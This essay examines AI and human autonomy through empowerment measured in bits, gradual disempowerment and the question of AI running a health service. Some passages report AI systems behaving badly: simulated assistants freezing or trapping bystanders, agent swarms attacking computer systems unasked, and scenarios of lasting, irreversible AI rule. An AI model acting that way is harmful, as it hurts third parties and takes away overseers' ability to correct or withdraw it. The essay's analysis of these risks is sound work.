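People with the least stable lives used AI for the widest range of problems and reported the largest gains. Angela, who had lost a parent, drifted away from her friends and was juggling several jobs, called her chatbot her adviser and big sister. She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. In the Claude conversations, vulnerable users had higher rates of disempowerment potential. The two studies covered different people, but those with the least support probably have the most to gain and lose from an assistant. Angela may have been right to leave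 her partner, but an assistant that usually agrees with its user would have been a poor guide to whether she should.

### Counting options in bits

Computer scientists have a formal measure of control that does not depend on how anyone feels. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 and called it empowerment. It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *A* is what she does and *S* is the state that follows, it equals

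*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*).

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the state before anyone knows what she did, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once they know. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Empowerment is the largest value of *I*(*A*; *S*) across all the ways she could choose her actions. When each action always leads to the same state, empowerment is log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of different states she can bring about.

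A woman in an electric wheelchair is on a three-by-three grid of squares. At each step she can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, and a move into a wall leaves her where she is. From the centre she can reach five squares in one step, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. From a corner she can reach only three, which gives 1.58 bits. If she plans two steps ahead from the centre, she can reach all nine squares and has 3.17 bits. If her brakes are locked, she can reach only the square she is on and has zero bits.

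Now suppose the controls fail, and the chair moves to one of the five squares at random whatever she presses. She may still end up in any of them, but knowing what she pressed doesn't help predict which one. The uncertainty is 2.32 bits both before and after learning what she pressed, so her empowerment is zero. The measure therefore counts only what she can bring about.

### Helping one person at another's expense

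An assistant could use this measure to help someone without knowing what she wants, by keeping as many possibilities open to her as it can. But this may leave other people with fewer possibilities. Suppose the woman is in a larger room, where a box blocks one of her four directions. She can reach four squares, so she has 2 bits. A robot moves the box, which raises her to 2.32 bits, and puts it down beside a man standing in a corner. He could reach three squares and can now reach only two, so he falls from 1.58 bits to 1, which is a larger change than her gain.

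In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how often an assistant disempowers a bystander while helping its user. They simulated rooms on a five-by-five grid, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that learned to help the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if he had less empowerment than he would have had with an assistant that acted at random. Some assistants tried to increase the user's empowerment, while others tried to infer her goal and help her reach it. The table gives the share of 100 rooms in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

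| What the assistant could do | Aim: user's empowerment | Aim: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant's goal was to harm the bystander, but in some rooms the assistant left him trapped behind a box because freeing him would not have helped the user. The assistant that pursued the user's goal, when it was able to freeze him, did so whenever he moved near her. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated his movements as noise that interfered with the goal. The assistant that pursued her empowerment was already built on the assumption that he moved at random, so stopping him was less useful to it.

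These are toy worlds, and the simulated bystander never complains or finds another route, as a person would. The percentages also show how often he lost control, but not how much. Still, the harm clearly depended on the assistant's aim as well as its power, since the same rooms gave very different results. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that aimed to increase the two people's combined empowerment. In about half of the rooms where the bystander had lost empowerment, he now gained some, and in the rest his empowerment did not change significantly. However, the user reached her goals less often, and somebody would still have to decide how much each person's control should count.

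### Why many options are not autonomy

Empowerment measures something close to agency, but a person can have high empowerment and little autonomy because the formula treats all states alike. Someone choosing among 1,024 breakfast cereals has 10 bits of empowerment, while a teacher deciding whether to leave her profession has one. Raz's man in the pit, who can choose when to eat and which ear to scratch, could score well if an observer described his position in enough detail.

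The measure could give more weight to the states that matter to the person, but the assistant would then need to know what those are, and the measure was appealing because it let the assistant help her without knowing. The measure is more useful as an alarm, because a fall from several bits to none is bad for almost anyone, whatever they value.

The measure also does not capture who controls a person's choice. Empowerment is a maximum over every way of choosing, so it depends on what a person could do, not why she does it. If a system adjusted the teacher's mood until she was glad to follow its plans, but left all her other options open, her empowerment would not change. A kindly master who never interferes would not reduce his slave's empowerment either, because the calculation does not include his power to interfere.

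Yang and colleagues in fact use a variant called effective empowerment, which replaces the maximum with the mutual information produced by people's actual behavior. This would register a teacher who had stopped varying her choices, since someone who always does the same thing scores zero. But a nun who chose her way of life after years of thought and has kept to it also scores zero. Neither version measures whether a person made her own decisions or a system made them for her.

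People also use their autonomy to give up options. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, though this reduced his empowerment nearly to zero while they sang. An assistant that aimed only to keep his options open would have left him untied.

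## How the debate over advanced AI draws the line

A patient can ignore an AI assistant's advice about her own treatment, but she has to live with the way her country runs its hospitals. Suppose a government could buy a system to set health budgets, choose drugs and decide who has an operation first, and it would run the health service better than the health ministry does. People who now wait two years in pain for a new hip would wait a month, and doctors would catch many cancers they now find too late.

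The government could use the system as an adviser whose recommendations officials could ignore. It could let the system manage the ministry and make most decisions, while ministers kept the power to reverse them and enough trained staff to take over. Or it could accept permanent rule, in which parliament closes the ministry and nobody can correct or replace the system afterwards. Permanent rule might relieve somewhat more suffering than management, because ministers sometimes overrule good decisions.

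The writers who hold the main positions on advanced AI were not discussing this case, so we have to infer from their general views what each would permit.

### Relief that people may refuse

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) takes up the hopes of Bacon and Descartes. Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, imagines AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can direct experiments as well as analyse them. He guesses that they would make major discoveries about ten times as fast as people do, so that medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He expects this to prevent or cure most infectious diseases, cancers and mental illnesses. He is open to even faster progress over those years, but very sceptical that a century's worth could happen in one year, because experiments take time however intelligent the researcher is.

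Amodei would allow AI in much of the health service. He thinks it could plan campaigns against disease better than people do, organise supplies, and help citizens get the benefits the law entitles them to. But he does not think governments will or should hand their economic policy to an AI, even a capable one, and he does not propose replacing judges. So he would probably accept the system as an adviser or manager but reject its permanent rule.

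Amodei also considers people who turn the benefits down. Those who are worst at making decisions might refuse the technology that would help them decide, and fall further and further behind. He still thinks it would be wrong to coerce them, and hopes that better scientific understanding will persuade them. His position is roughly that relief should reach people as fast as possible, provided they can refuse it.

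One of his examples shows why this test isn't enough. He suggests that health workers could fight malaria by using gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a whole population, to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. He likes that this takes a few central actions instead of treatment for millions of people. But villagers cannot refuse a gene drive the way they can refuse a vaccine. Much health policy is similar, since a patient cannot decline the closure of her nearest hospital. People need a say in such decisions as well as a right to refuse treatment.

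### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them would live if better medicine came sooner. Bostrom (2026) uses this fact in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue against long delays in building superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during the operation but will certainly die without it. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead.

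His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he estimates that they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then gives people more quality-adjusted years if

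*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The 97 per cent figure depends on the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom's model has no separate term for self-rule, but its quality weights can account for it. Suppose a woman thinks that a year under a system nobody can stop is worth half as much as a year of her present life. If she stands to live 1,400 years, the highest risk she should accept falls only from 97 to 94 per cent. If she stands to live 60 years, she should refuse even a perfectly safe launch, because 60 years at half value are worth less than the 40 she would otherwise have at full value. So when the promised relief is large enough, self-rule barely affects the result, even for someone who values it highly.

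Waiting may make a launch safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. If the risk of catastrophe falls at a constant proportional rate *k*, Bostrom's assumptions imply that people gain the most years by launching when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

Above that level, another year of safety research saves more expected years of life than are lost to ordinary deaths during that year. For a starting risk of 50 per cent and the life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, the formula gives these delays.

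| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | About 9 years |
| 50% | About 4 years |
| 90% | Under 2 years |

The best delay is longest when research reduces the risk fairly slowly. Waiting achieves little if research hardly reduces the risk, and a long wait is unnecessary if research reduces it very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and the delays he prefers are mostly under ten years unless the initial risk is very high. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

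The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to risk her own life, whereas a company or government that launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of healthy 20-year-olds, who have much more to lose than the average person. Bostrom's limit shows when a launch would raise average life expectancy, but raising the average does not give anyone the right to impose the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls such arguments for acceleration abhorrent, though at 58 he has more to gain from speed than most people.

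The result also depends on counting only people who already exist, a restriction that Bostrom states openly and adopts only for this paper. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had counted everyone who might ever live, and calculated that cutting the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that ordinary people also want things that no count of life-years includes, such as living in a world they understand. Someone who replied accepted this but pointed out that, although wanting one's children to have happy lives is a reason to wait, wanting the same for one's ageing parents is a reason to hurry.

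In the health-care case, Bostrom's test would permit permanent rule by the system if it gave people more good years on average after allowing for the risk of disaster. Patients stay in pain while parliament debates, which is a strong reason to start using the system soon. It is a much weaker reason to give up the power to withdraw it, because most of the relief would arrive as soon as the system began work as an adviser or a manager.

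### What a slower pace concedes

By 2026 Amodei himself wanted to slow down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

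An Anthropic co-founder's plan to pace AI development has three steps: independent evaluators with permanent access inside AI companies, agreed limits on the pace of progress within democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Pacing would not halt training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

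Amodei still expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he thinks that even "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. Nobody knows how many of them earlier AI would save, but Amodei accepts that some relief may have to wait until people can control the system that provides it. He also argues that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate.

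The concession has limits. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way for companies to do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, so Anthropic might give up less this way than by slowing down alone. In a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

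Amodei's critics mostly dispute his estimate of how much time is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement, and calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good choices can make the risks small. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down if necessary. This argument holds even for someone who shares Amodei's optimism, because the ability to slow down has little downside until someone uses it.

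### The encyclical and technical rule

Pope Leo XIV thinks it right to relieve suffering, but in *Magnifica Humanitas* he criticises the technocratic paradigm. His predecessor Francis used that term in *Laudato si'* (2015) for the habit of treating the world as material to master by technical means. Francis thought the habit had spread to economic and political life, where people could hardly think of technology as a mere tool any more.

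A health system could have this fault without making any mistakes by its own standard. Suppose it is designed to minimise deaths and days in pain, and it closes a village maternity ward because a hospital forty miles away has better results. Some mothers would accept slightly worse odds to give birth near their families. If the system cannot take that preference into account, their complaint cannot affect its decision.

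Leo also calls for "disarming" AI. In a health service, this could mean denying both the system and its supplier the power to coerce. The system could advise a patient to lose weight, but it could not withhold her operation until she did. Its supplier could not threaten to switch it off in a dispute over the price. These limits would preserve most of the system's usefulness, and Pettit would favour them for the same reason he objects to the kindly master.

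Leo also argues that a morality set by a few people is not enough, even if they are wise and well-meaning. Somebody has to decide, for example, how much a year of a child's life counts against a year of a pensioner's, and a small team of programmers and ethicists has no special right to decide that for a whole country. People who reject Leo's authority as pope can still accept this objection.

Catholic social teaching also offers a more practical test in the principle of subsidiarity, which Pius XI stated in 1931. Larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do for themselves. A national system could match kidneys to patients across the country, since no village can do that, but it should leave decisions about a birth or a deathbed to the patient, her family and her carers. Subsidiarity takes its name from the Latin for help. A defender of permanent rule might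 argue that it allows larger bodies to step in when smaller ones fail, as the ministry has, but making sure the ministry could never work again would go well beyond helping it.

### How control could disappear slowly

Permanent rule could come about even if Parliament rejected it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. People have influence not only through voting and choosing what to buy, but also because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. If AI makes their cooperation unnecessary, people may lose this influence without anyone deciding to take it away.

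The process could begin in the economy. Firms that replace workers with cheaper AI grow faster than firms that don't, so even reluctant employers have to follow. Wages become a smaller share of income, and people have less money to spend. Companies then have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and workers can no longer win concessions by refusing to work.

Culture used to depend on people to make it and pass it on, so an idea that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to die out with them. Once AI systems write much of the news, tell stories and keep people company, ideas can spread because they suit those systems or hold people's attention, even if they do people no good.

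States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses machines for administration and defence needs its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a state that lives on oil money and so can ignore its people.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might ask the state to restrain the AI companies, but the state now relies on those companies for revenue, and the companies' systems help shape what voters believe. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, because competition would still reward owners who gave their systems more to do.

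In the health service, the AI manager might take over scheduling, then diagnosis, and then the training of young doctors. Twenty years later, ministers still have the legal power to reverse its decisions, but nobody on their staff can tell them which ones to reverse, and few doctors could run a ward without it. The government used to have to negotiate when nurses went on strike, but now it can wait. Under the test that *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, the government may use the system only while people could take back control in practice and have enough influence to make the government do so.

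In an online comment on the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could, at little extra cost, make every AI system do what its designers intended. People could then ask their own systems how to protect their influence and act on the answers before it was too late. The objection is serious because Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why well-advised people would let themselves lose control. They can reply that good advice does not remove competition. Every hospital director may know that the country needs doctors who can work without the AI system, but no director wants to pay to train them.

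The comparison with oil states also offers some reassurance, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still staff the government offices and the army, so their state has never become independent of them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but do not measure how fast it works. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies leave open whether even the first step, the loss of medical skill, is common.

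### Tools for deliberation

Brendan McCord founded the Cosmos Institute, an American nonprofit that brings philosophy into AI development. Its writers care most about people's ability to direct their own lives, and they distinguish tools that extend deliberation from tools that replace it. Koralus, who directs an Oxford laboratory that works with the institute, designed his AI tutor to extend deliberation by asking questions.

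Some people in the debate over advanced AI fear what Alexis de Tocqueville described in *Democracy in America* (1840). He imagined a mild, far-sighted government that would look after its citizens' needs and pleasures while keeping them in permanent childhood. He asked why it should not also spare them the trouble of thinking and the pain of living, which is almost what the best advertisement for the health system would offer.

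Suppose the same money could pay for a thousand hip operations or keep twenty people with a rare cancer alive for another year. A tool could extend deliberation by presenting this choice to an assembly of citizens, showing them what each option would mean, and helping them consider whether they would say the same if one of the cancer patients were their sister. It would replace deliberation if it instead inferred the public's values from people's messages and medical records and spent the money accordingly. The inference might be accurate, but the citizens would not have considered the question, and some would have changed their minds if they had.

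Under this position, the system may therefore advise people and manage tasks on which their values differ little, such as routing ambulances. It may apply rules about who goes first only if people have examined those rules and can revise them. Permanent rule by the system would be unacceptable because it would leave citizens with nothing to deliberate about.

Most of the people deliberating are not the ones suffering, so if the assembly chooses badly, its members gain some practice in self-government while someone else loses a year of life. Enoch made a similar point about people who refuse to defer on moral questions when others bear the risk. Assemblies could reduce this harm by giving seats to patients and by debating the rules once a year while the system kept working under the old ones. They could not remove it, because an assembly with real power to decide can decide wrongly.

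### Rules that developers give their models

Developers have to answer some of these questions in advance. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic describes the character it wants its models to have. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. The table compares the constitution with the late 2025 version of the Model Spec.

| Subject | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
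|---|---|---|
| Reliance | People may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Claude should help those who come to it for comfort find other support too. | The assistant should support people's ties to others and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance. |
| A user's choices | If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour her autonomy. | The assistant may push back but should respect her final decision. It must not steer her towards an agenda of its own. |
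| Concentrated power | Claude should refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, including Anthropic. | OpenAI will not allow the use of its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. |
| Human control | Claude should not undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down. | The assistant must not pursue aims such as preserving itself or avoiding shutdown. |

Anthropic's test for reliance is much like Frankfurt's and Christman's and has the same weakness. People who have grown used to a system may endorse their reliance on it because they have forgotten the alternative. OpenAI's rule covers loneliness and emotional attachment, so it would protect a patient who talked to the health system every night but would do little for a ministry whose officials had forgotten how to plan.

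Anthropic and OpenAI differ more sharply over power. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power in the past needed many soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could remove that need. It therefore wants Claude to refuse as those people might have, and to judge whether power is legitimate by how someone gained it, whether it is accountable, and whether it is used openly. OpenAI states its rule on civic participation mainly as a commitment by the company, and tells its models not to act as enforcers of morality. A model that can refuse illegitimate orders is a useful safeguard if it judges well, but deciding which orders are illegitimate gives it some power of its own.

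Both sets of rules would let the system advise the ministry or manage hospitals under its supervision. Permanent rule by the system is harder to classify, because parliament might vote for it lawfully and openly. It would still fail Anthropic's test of accountability, since nobody could remove the system afterwards. Anthropic also calls for extreme caution about giving AI high-stakes power that people cannot take back, and wants to avoid such decisions for now where possible. OpenAI's principle that humanity should control how people use AI also supports caution here.

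These rules restrain the models much more than they restrain the companies. Anthropic admits in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's answers might not always follow the document. Either company could also rewrite its rules after a change of owner. Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Many others contributed, but this is still close to what Leo objects to, which is a few people setting the morality of a system that millions use. A ministry that bought such a system would need a second supplier and a contract that let it keep the version it had tested. Otherwise the company could dominate the ministry, however well the model behaved.

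### Disagreements about facts and about values

Applied to the health service, the positions differ less than their authors' rhetoric might suggest.

| Position | Adviser | Manager that ministers can overrule | Permanent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Yes, if patients can refuse treatment | Probably not |
| Bostrom's count of life-years | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it adds more good years than it risks |
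| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Yes | Yes, if it leaves local and personal decisions alone | No |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Yes, if officials keep their skills | Only while people could really take over | No |
| Cosmos Institute | Yes, if it helps people deliberate | For means, and under rules that citizens can revise | No |
| Developers' rules | Yes | Yes, under legitimate oversight | No, or only with extreme caution |

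All of them would let the system advise, so none of these positions would support a government that left patients in pain because it distrusted all AI. Nearly all would also let the system manage under some conditions. They disagree about a question of fact, whether ministers could really take back control after twenty years. A government could investigate this by switching the system off in one region for a week each year and recording what happened to the patients. Amodei and Lifland's dispute is also factual. Both want people to keep control, but they disagree about how long it takes to learn how.

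Even for someone who cares only about saving lives, the choice between permanent rule and management can depend on how likely the system is to fail. Suppose that permanent rule saves 500 more lives a year than management while the system works, because no minister overrules it wrongly. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the system goes badly wrong, after which it causes 5,000 deaths a year. Ministers who kept control could fix this after a year, but under permanent rule it would continue indefinitely. Over thirty years, keeping control would then save about 6,800 more lives on average. If the yearly chance of failure were half a per cent, permanent rule would save about 3,600 more.

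These figures are invented, but they separate the two kinds of disagreement. At 1 per cent, people who value only lives and people who value self-rule should both keep the ministry. At half a per cent they disagree, and those who keep the ministry must be willing to say that self-rule is worth about 120 deaths a year. Many people already accept this kind of trade-off in other areas. For example, they would not replace elections with a council of doctors, even if the doctors would write better laws on smoking.

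They should ask who is harmed by keeping the ministry, though. Keeping it protects the self-rule of citizens as a group, in which each citizen has only a tiny share. A woman who has waited two years for a hip operation under the ministry has lost much of the control she had over her own life, and the system would give it back to her. She could reasonably care more about being able to walk to work than about her one vote in several million. Her claim is a strong reason to let the system manage the waiting list now, but a weaker reason to make the arrangement permanent. She would get her operation in a month whether or not it was permanent, and if the system later began to neglect patients like her, her vote would be one of the few ways she could change it.
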